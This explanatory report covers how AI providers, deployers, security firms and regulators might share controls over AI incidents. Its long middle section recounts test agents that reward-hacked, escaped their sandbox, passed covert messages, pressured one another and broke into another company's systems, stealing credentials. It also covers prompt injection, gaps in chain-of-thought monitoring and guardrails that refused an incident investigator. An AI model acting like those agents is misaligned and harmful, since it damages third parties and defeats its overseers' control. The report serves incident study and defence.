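# Shared controls for AI incidents: cooperation between AI providers, security firms and regulators

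## Who the parties are and why no single one can control an AI incident

When an AI system causes a security breach or helps an attacker commit one, several organisations usually each hold part of the evidence and part of the means to stop it. An AI provider develops the model or sells access to it. A deployer uses the model in its own work or products. Security firms protect, monitor and investigate their customers' computer systems, and regulators receive reports and may open an inquiry. In 2025 and 2026, companies and public bodies made several proposals for shared controls. A control is a measure, such as a permission limit or a log, that prevents, detects, limits or records harmful activity. Controls are shared when several organisations agree on who operates them, who may see the evidence and what triggers them.

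An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or compromise causes harm or a breach of security. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, offers governments a definition based on harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities and the environment. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss is a narrower category, covering events that could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody stopped them or by chance. If a burglar opens an unlocked door but runs off when a dog barks, the unlocked door is a hazard and the attempted burglary is a near miss.

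### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a construction company with 300 employees buys an AI assistant for its staff. The assistant runs on a provider's model, reads incoming email and can send files from the company's shared drive. It is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task by using software tools, often without anyone approving each step. It reaches the mailboxes and the drive with access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another on a user's behalf.

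A company receives an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. Below the invoice, an instruction in white text on a white background says to find the company's latest bids and send them to an outside address. When an employee asks the AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant sends the bids. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows the attacker's instructions. The model had guardrails, which are safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests or a filter block them, but they did not stop the assistant because a request to forward PDFs does not look dangerous.

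The invented example resembles a real case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it, so it counts as a near miss. The public advisories still don't explain why the assistant complied. According to the paper, investigators would need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the change history of Microsoft's defences to find out.

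In the construction company's case, the provider holds the record closest to the fault. Its logs can show the email as the model received it, the model's written reasoning, the command that followed and the account behind the request. The provider may also notice the same white text in the traffic of fifty other customers. But it may not keep these records for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default (up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies), and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by consultants at Deloitte, describes a hypothetical company that discovers someone has been exploiting its assistant for three weeks. Under a 30-day rule, that company would have nine days left to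 ask for the first day's logs. To stop the harm, the provider can disable an account, tighten a guardrail for all customers or go back to an older model. But it cannot tell whether the outside address belongs to a thief or to the company's own architect.

The construction company knows which files were confidential and who gave the assistant access to the whole drive when one folder would have been enough. It can revoke the access token, which is probably the quickest way to stop this agent without disrupting anyone else's. Whether it can reconstruct the morning's events depends on what it logged beforehand. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record the user's identity, session identifiers, the prompt (redacted if necessary), and the versions of the model and its standing instructions. Without the versions, nobody can later establish which rules applied.

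A security firm watching the company's network might well miss the theft. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that an attacker's manipulation of a chatbot appears on the network as one more successful call from one program to another. The firm does see malware on machines, odd logins and traffic to addresses already seen in attacks on its other clients, and it can block such an address or isolate a computer.

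Regulators depend on what the other parties tell them. A regulator that receives reports from forty companies can recognise a campaign that looked like an isolated incident to each of them. It may also have the power to demand records, or enough standing that people read its warnings, but it does not stop an incident while it is happening. Some regulators can punish companies, while others can only collect and analyse information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines this difference using nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

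Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a real case in which the evidence was split in this way. Microsoft's incident responders found malware that used an OpenAI programming interface to relay an attacker's commands. They passed their findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled a key and an account that the attacker had apparently used. Microsoft could examine the infected machines but needed OpenAI, which could not see them, to disable the account. The joint review also found that the account had made only limited calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services, which nobody could have learned from the malware alone. The cooperation worked without a published scheme of shared controls, but these were two very large companies with a long commercial partnership. Somebody at Microsoft presumably knew whom to call, whereas the construction company does not.

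### How an AI incident differs from an ordinary breach

After an ordinary software breach, investigators can usually find the flaw, reproduce it and check that a patch closes it. This is much harder with AI agents because their behaviour varies between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agent configurations attempt 108 professional tasks five times each under identical conditions. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46% of the tasks moved between score bands (pass, partial or fail) over the five runs. These were work tasks, so the figures do not measure how often a prompt injection would succeed a second time, but they do make it unwise to conclude anything from a single failed attempt to repeat one. Agents also vary in the steps they take, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this complicates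 audits. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that investigators must reconstruct events from logs, because running the system again may produce something else. The party that holds the logs therefore has most of the evidence.

The faulty action may also use valid permissions. In the example, the assistant was authorized to read the drive and send files, and nobody had stolen a password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-authored, describes a similar scenario. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Incidents can also happen without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026)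 commented on a news report about an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

The provider also can't simply repair the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into a web form. Programmers beat the older attack by separating commands from data, so that the database never executes what a visitor types. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely and calls the model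 an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has real authority and outsiders can always trick it into misusing that authority. The sensible response is then to limit what the model may do. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, should have no more privileges at that moment than the stranger. If this is right, the most dependable remedy for a weakness in the provider's product is in the deployer's settings, so the two could easily dispute who is at fault.

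The risk can also change while the customer does nothing. Suppose the construction company tested its assistant with hidden instructions in March, and the assistant ignored them. If the provider updates the model in May, the March test no longer proves that the assistant will ignore such instructions. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o made the model markedly more flattering, and Ezell and colleagues observe that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. That fault was in the model's manner rather than its security, but an update can affect security in the same way.

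Customers often cannot find out that such a change has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation and programming interfaces of nine providers. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use is the one in the safety report. The study measured disclosure, and outsiders do not know how often providers change models unannounced. A deployer can monitor the answers for drift, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that "detection alone is not governance" when the provider can alter a hosted model without changing its address. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event, especially where the system has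 tools or private data. That seems right, but a deployer can only follow the advice if somebody tells it about the update.

### The argument for agreeing in advance

The first reason to coordinate is that no party in the example can establish what happened from its own records. The provider has the reasoning trace, the company has the permission records and the security firm has the traffic logs. When an intrusion runs from one company's systems into another's, as the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) did in July 2026, the record is split between at least two companies from the start.

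The ability to stop harm is as divided among the parties as the evidence is, and those who have the evidence cannot always act on it. The provider may be the first to recognise the white text as an attack, but only the company can revoke the token for its own drive. In such cases, the party that recognises the attack has to alert the one that can stop it.

One provider serves many customers, so a weakness in its model affects all their assistants, and an attack that works on the construction company may also work on a hospital. The OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* reports that attackers can adapt some prompt injections to new tasks and in some cases to different models, though evidence on this is still developing. It infers that no single country, company or institution can deal with the problem alone. One customer's report can help the provider protect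 thousands of others, but that customer gains little by sending it and may fear the publicity.

The last step in the argument is that an attack can finish before the parties agree on how to cooperate. If the company has to find the right person at the provider, and lawyers then have to settle whether the provider may release logs that contain other people's correspondence, the bids will be long gone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and they recommend coordinating with the major AI developers to compile threat information. This step has less evidence behind it than the others, since slow negotiation rarely leaves a public trace. But it doesn't depend on attacks of superhuman speed, because most attacks take less time than agreeing a contract.

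Palo Alto Networks' *The AI Imperative* adds an economic reason. Customers buy products for their features, not their safety constraints, so the security firm calls AI controls a "shared cost center" that no one company should bear alone and compares them to seat belts. The firm sells security products and would profit from more spending on them. Seat belts became universal largely through law, not through carmakers agreeing to share the cost, so the comparison also suggests a case for regulation that the firm does not quite make.

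### The cloud precedent and the main objection

Most proposals copy the shared responsibility model from cloud computing, which sets out in writing how a supplier and its customer divide security duties. *Shared Responsibility Model*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning its data, its applications and its firewall settings. The customer inherits some controls entirely from Amazon, such as the guards at the data centre. Both parties carry out others, such as patching, which Amazon does for its own infrastructure and the customer does for the operating system it has installed. The division also depends on the product, so a customer who rents a bare virtual machine has far more to do than one who rents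 finished storage. Independent audit reports, known as SOC reports, support this division. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) regards the reports as more important than the division itself, because naming who is responsible doesn't prove that they did the work.

The main objection is that when several parties own a duty, none of them is answerable for it. The Capital One breach only partly supports this. A hacker exploited a badly configured firewall at the American bank and took the data of 106 million people. According to the security firm Alert Logic, Amazon stated that its cloud had "functioned as designed", which was correct under the division of duties. But the bank was answerable, and it faced an expected bill of 100 to 150 million dollars. The written division of duties settled who would pay but did not prevent the breach.

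Responsibility is harder to divide with AI. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) complains that AI vendors frequently disclaim responsibility for real attacks by attributing them to "social engineering" or user misuse. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, a vendor's blog post and so not a neutral source, calls this deflection and cites Salesforce, which disputed reported weaknesses as customer configuration issues. CyberScoop's *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, an opinion piece from the Biden years, described a similar pattern in government, with federal officials looking to industry for security while industry looked to legislators. Even within one company, Meghnagi and colleagues count "at least four owners" of an AI incident, from the security team to the legal office, and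 expect that nobody will respond if ownership is unclear.

Supporters of shared controls accept the diagnosis and blame vaguely defined responsibilities. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* describes the same accusations, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the model. The industry coalition proposes making a single party responsible for each component, as do several other schemes for dividing AI controls. But a prompt injection passes through several components on its way to the data, and in the coalition's example of a leaking chatbot, four parties are each responsible for part of the failure. Assigning responsibility by component may well settle who repairs what, but it is less clear that it settles who shuts the system down in the first hour.

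Actual incidents could show which of the two views is right. The objection would be stronger if companies with a written division of duties still left an attacker connected while they argued over who was responsible for the fault, or cited the division as a reason to withhold logs. It would be weaker if a party named beforehand cut off access quickly, the companies involved could publish one account of the facts, and any remaining dispute concerned a particular control instead of the whole incident. The comparison will be rough, since organisations that write such agreements are probably better prepared anyway. Fewer public disputes would prove little by themselves, because companies that all prefer to stay silent also have few of them.

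## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Both companies have since published accounts detailed enough to establish what each knew on a given day, so the case is a good test of the claim that agreements between companies would shorten such incidents. Most of the missed chances were inside OpenAI, before Hugging Face had anything to report.

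### The test and its one connection to the outside

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with the usual safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and never intended to release.

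Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. To install software packages, agents could reach Artifactory, a package store developed by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet, so any agent that found a way to misuse Artifactory could use its connection.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. AI developers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that most agents already had the correct answer through cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an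 agent arrived at its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

### Warnings from May to early July

On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to attack Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. (The table of events at the end of the same report dates the first such file to 20 April.) On 12 May another agent left a note asking for a file missing from its task. Other agents found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. On 26 May agents used a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet.

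Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was trying one connection after another to see which would work. Responders correctly concluded that this came from an ExploitGym run and that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents from these tests were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

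The June alert also makes it harder to accept OpenAI's explanation of the following week as complete. The company writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July. But responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Either nobody passed these findings up to the leaders, or the leaders received them and didn't understand their significance. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how this happened.

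Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. On 5 July responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route by which the agents had gained administrator rights. A rebuilt copy, without the old messages, was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

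The fix was only partial. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on 6 July, but it still had a connection to the internet. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC), an agent used that connection to open an outside website. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

### The intrusion, 9 to 13 July

On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base for attacks elsewhere. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July agents obtained secrets from one of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and that afternoon they ran their first command on one of these servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator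 access to several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

By the end of 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached production.

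Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the others were doing something "clearly unethical" and left. Another agent hesitated to attack an outside company, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not reliably distrust instructions from one another.

The companies date the intrusion differently. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the logs, covers 17,613 actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 13 July. Most of them led nowhere, as Fortune (2026) noted from Hugging Face's description. OpenAI places the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The dates probably differ because the replay starts with a stage when the agents were still confined to a third party's sandbox. When Reuters gave the dates as 11 to 13 July, OpenAI replied that the Reuters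 report contained "several inaccuracies" without naming any, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own report later gave the same dates.

### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials before it knew who the attacker was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system that appeared to build on a tool for security research. By then the company had reported the incident to law enforcement, although it did not know which model was behind the attack. After commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, its investigators used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

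On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. The date of the contact comes from OpenAI's report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), lists it under 16 July.

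By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network again. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the machines running Artifactory. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

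The agents had been keeping stolen material in an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also recorded the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account during its own investigation. OpenAI learned of its role in the intrusion from this exchange.

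OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July in a statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could not tell from the statement that the alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, or that OpenAI had learned of the connection to the intrusion from Hugging Face's answer.

Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family, and they locked its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Yet OpenAI says all training and use of the research model and its derivatives ended on 25 July. On 29 July, more than a month after the alert of 27 June, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

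### Which organisation could stop what

The intrusion passed through systems belonging to at least four organisations, and each had a different means of interrupting it.

| Organisation | Part in the incident | Control it held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the models, the sandboxes and its own copy of Artifactory | Could stop the tests, cut the internet connection and withdraw the models; held the agents' written reasoning |
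| JFrog | Develops Artifactory | Could repair the software, but could not install the repair on OpenAI's copy |
| Modal | Hosted the customer's application that agents used as a base | Kept customers' systems separate; the customer was responsible for the application's own security |
| Hugging Face | Owned the production systems that the agents broke into | Could close flaws in its dataset processing, revoke credentials and rebuild servers; held the log of the attack |

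Modal stated that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's report supports this. As in the Capital One case, the attacker got in through the customer's part of the system, here an application that according to OpenAI required no authentication (Willison mentions a weak key). OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that agents entered during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two.

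JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the company's part as a success, saying that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. The cooperation does seem to have been quick, and JFrog released fixes for all its customers. But the system was patched only against known flaws, and by OpenAI's account agents were back on the internet two days after the rebuild, through a different flaw that neither company knew about. JFrog also points out that it can patch its cloud service for everyone at once, while customers who run their own copy have to install the update themselves, as OpenAI did.

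### Demands for transparency, and CrowdStrike's part

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was conciliatory at first, saying there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's side (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI's first statement quoted him welcoming the collaboration. But it gave no dates for the attack, and by 24 July other AI executives were demanding more detail, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear.

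On 25 July Delangue wrote that he had met OpenAI's executives and made several requests. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes two of them. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, and he wanted $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. Two days later Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models under a programme for vetted defenders.

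OpenAI presented its reconstruction at Black Hat on 5 August and published the full report three weeks later. The presentation and report largely met the demand for details, including some that embarrassed the company, such as the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's August publications do not mention the $100 million.

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, joined early in OpenAI's response to check the company's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and in Hugging Face's, and how this had affected other companies. It also helped OpenAI decide what to change. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike validated key findings but does not set out the firm's conclusions separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether CrowdStrike disagreed with anything. OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often have investigators work for their lawyers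 so that they can keep the results confidential in later lawsuits. This limits how far a security firm's work can serve as shared evidence. OpenAI separately arranged for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to review the agents' behaviour at its offices, and they reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What OpenAI found in retrospect, and what it changed

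Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It did not run the monitor on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is plausible but somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring techniques in its investigation specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had already occurred. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June responders received one, understood it correctly and let the run continue.

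OpenAI also built a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production, this rate "can drop over 100x", though the drop may not always be that large. The technical report describes a similar result for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as preliminary. Even a hundredfold drop might protect less than it appears to, because these agents shared what they found. If one agent in a large test gets out and posts its method, the others can use it without having to discover it themselves.

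It makes sense to leave some safeguards off when testing a model's most dangerous capabilities, because the test is worthless if a filter blocks the attempt. This reason applies much less to monitoring, because a monitor can alert staff without interfering with the model's work until someone decides to stop it. OpenAI could therefore have measured those capabilities and still been warned.

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI had also restricted its research network's internet access and begun building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

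The changes to escalation deal most directly with what went wrong. OpenAI is writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve its restart. When the monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the paged staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

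Under the 30-minute rule, staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and staff had followed it, they would have paused the tests by about 13:00, well before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have stopped the run of 27 June if somebody had classed that alert as severe. Staff misjudged its severity at the time, so a lot depends on how OpenAI defines severity.

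### What contact between the companies could have changed

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's disclosure the victim's view and says OpenAI supplied the missing part on 21 July. The evidence was split between the two companies, just as supporters of shared controls describe. Hugging Face had OpenAI's server address in its records, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and the stolen credentials.

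Better contact could have shortened the week between the end of the intrusion on 13 July and the discovery of its source. If OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July had gone through an agreed channel between security teams, with a routine exchange of suspicious addresses and account names, the two companies might have found the match that day. They found it on 20 July in little more than one conversation. With a match on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents took over its research cluster, and Hugging Face could have told the police where the attack came from. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the address by 17 July, which neither company has made clear. Hugging Face might also have hesitated to share evidence from a criminal complaint with a company that appeared in it.

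None of this would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had finished there on 13 July. Preventing the intrusion required earlier action, and almost all the earlier failures were inside OpenAI. The team that saw the message board in May did not get its observation to the people who needed it. The on-call staff let the run continue in June. In July, two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, the company restarted its tests with the chain-of-thought monitor still off. Hugging Face could not have corrected any of these failures because it did not know about them.

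The contact between OpenAI and JFrog is a useful comparison because it worked. OpenAI reported the flaw within a day of opening its investigation and blocked the known route without waiting for an update, but the agents found another way out.

A warning in May could have prompted Hugging Face to look for exposed access tokens on its platform, perhaps including the 14 that agents found in a public dataset in July. On 13 May an OpenAI agent used a Hugging Face token that somebody had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May agents in another experiment found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and an application that relayed their traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the tokens at the time, and Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets without being asked.

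A supporter of shared controls could reasonably reply that an outside commitment would have changed the decisions inside OpenAI, though the incident offers no direct evidence for this. If the company had promised to warn other platforms whenever agents in a closed test reached the internet, the team that saw this happen in May would have had somebody to tell and a duty to do it, and the on-call staff in June would have had to explain to outsiders why the run was continuing. But a company that loses track of a warning internally may also fail to send it to others. OpenAI's new protocol covers who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". It gives staff 30 minutes to decide whether to pause a test but sets no deadline for deciding whether to notify anyone.

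## Access to AI models for people investigating attacks

Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion. They wanted language models to do most of the reading, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

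Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, used the company's technical timeline of 27 July to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable model families. Hugging Face may also have tried other companies' models, since its first disclosure mentioned "providers" in the plural, but Forlini names only Anthropic's.

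### Why a guardrail cannot recognise an investigator

The attacking agents had cut their data into chunks, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to undo the scrambling and found the rest. They needed the full list because a company can only revoke a stolen credential if it knows about the theft. But a request to decode an attacker's payload looks much like a request for help with an attack, and by this account Opus and Fable treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

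A guardrail of this kind evaluates the text it receives. An investigator might paste in a script that copies a server's credentials and ask how it works, and a thief who has bought the script but cannot get it to run might send the same request. The two cases differ in who owns the server and whether the script has already run there, which the guardrail cannot determine from the text. The investigator can add that she is responding to an incident, but so can the thief. To distinguish them, the provider has to find out who is behind the account before the request arrives.

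Running the model locally also protected Hugging Face's data. The log referred to credentials that the attacker had harvested, and the analysis sent none of them outside the company's systems. With a hosted model, the investigators would have sent copies to another company while still dealing with the theft. Revoking the credentials first would have made sending them safer, but the investigators needed the log to learn which ones to revoke.

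### Who was responsible for the refusals

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's Delangue as saying that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident, when attackers respect no guardrails. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit that published a post-mortem of the incident, calls the imbalance between responders and attackers "guardrail asymmetry".

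Delangue's business is built around open models, so his conclusion suits his company. Sacks has a good case about reading logs, since an open model did that successfully. His case is weaker for building new attacks, because the best commercial models are more capable than the open ones, and a provider that unlocked them for everybody would also help attackers. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Anthropic also had a recent reason to be strict. According to Forlini, the American government used export controls in June to block distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a way around its cyber guardrails.

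Others could answer that Hugging Face should have applied for an exemption in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both had schemes for verified-defender access, in which a provider vets security workers and then gives them a model that refuses fewer cyber tasks. OpenAI launched its scheme in February, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and Anthropic was taking applications by April through a form called *Cyber Use Case*. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said after the incident that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the guardrails. She was wrong, because both schemes predated the incident. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its scheme only afterwards, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention an earlier application to either company.

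Enrolling would probably have helped Hugging Face, but only partly. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the scheme at that time as covering Opus and Sonnet, so Fable would presumably have kept refusing. Anthropic also required participants to let it retain their data, so Hugging Face would have lost the privacy it gained by working locally. Many other defenders were also getting refusals at high rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A platform of Hugging Face's size should arguably have applied beforehand. But most organisations do not expect to investigate an attack by AI agents, so a scheme that only helps those who applied early will leave many victims without help.

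### How verified-defender access works

OpenAI's scheme is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products, and has had two tiers since August 2026. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches |
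| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and research into weaknesses |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system, including writing the tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks that test critical systems such as power grids |

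Someone investigating an attack would normally need only Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires one administrator to apply for the whole organisation, give its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. The organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and, at least every seven days, replaces the API keys its programs use to reach the model. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Anthropic and the American government review every application for Specialized Access together.

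OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities and the work they want to do. Buying its products does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan. They verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key.

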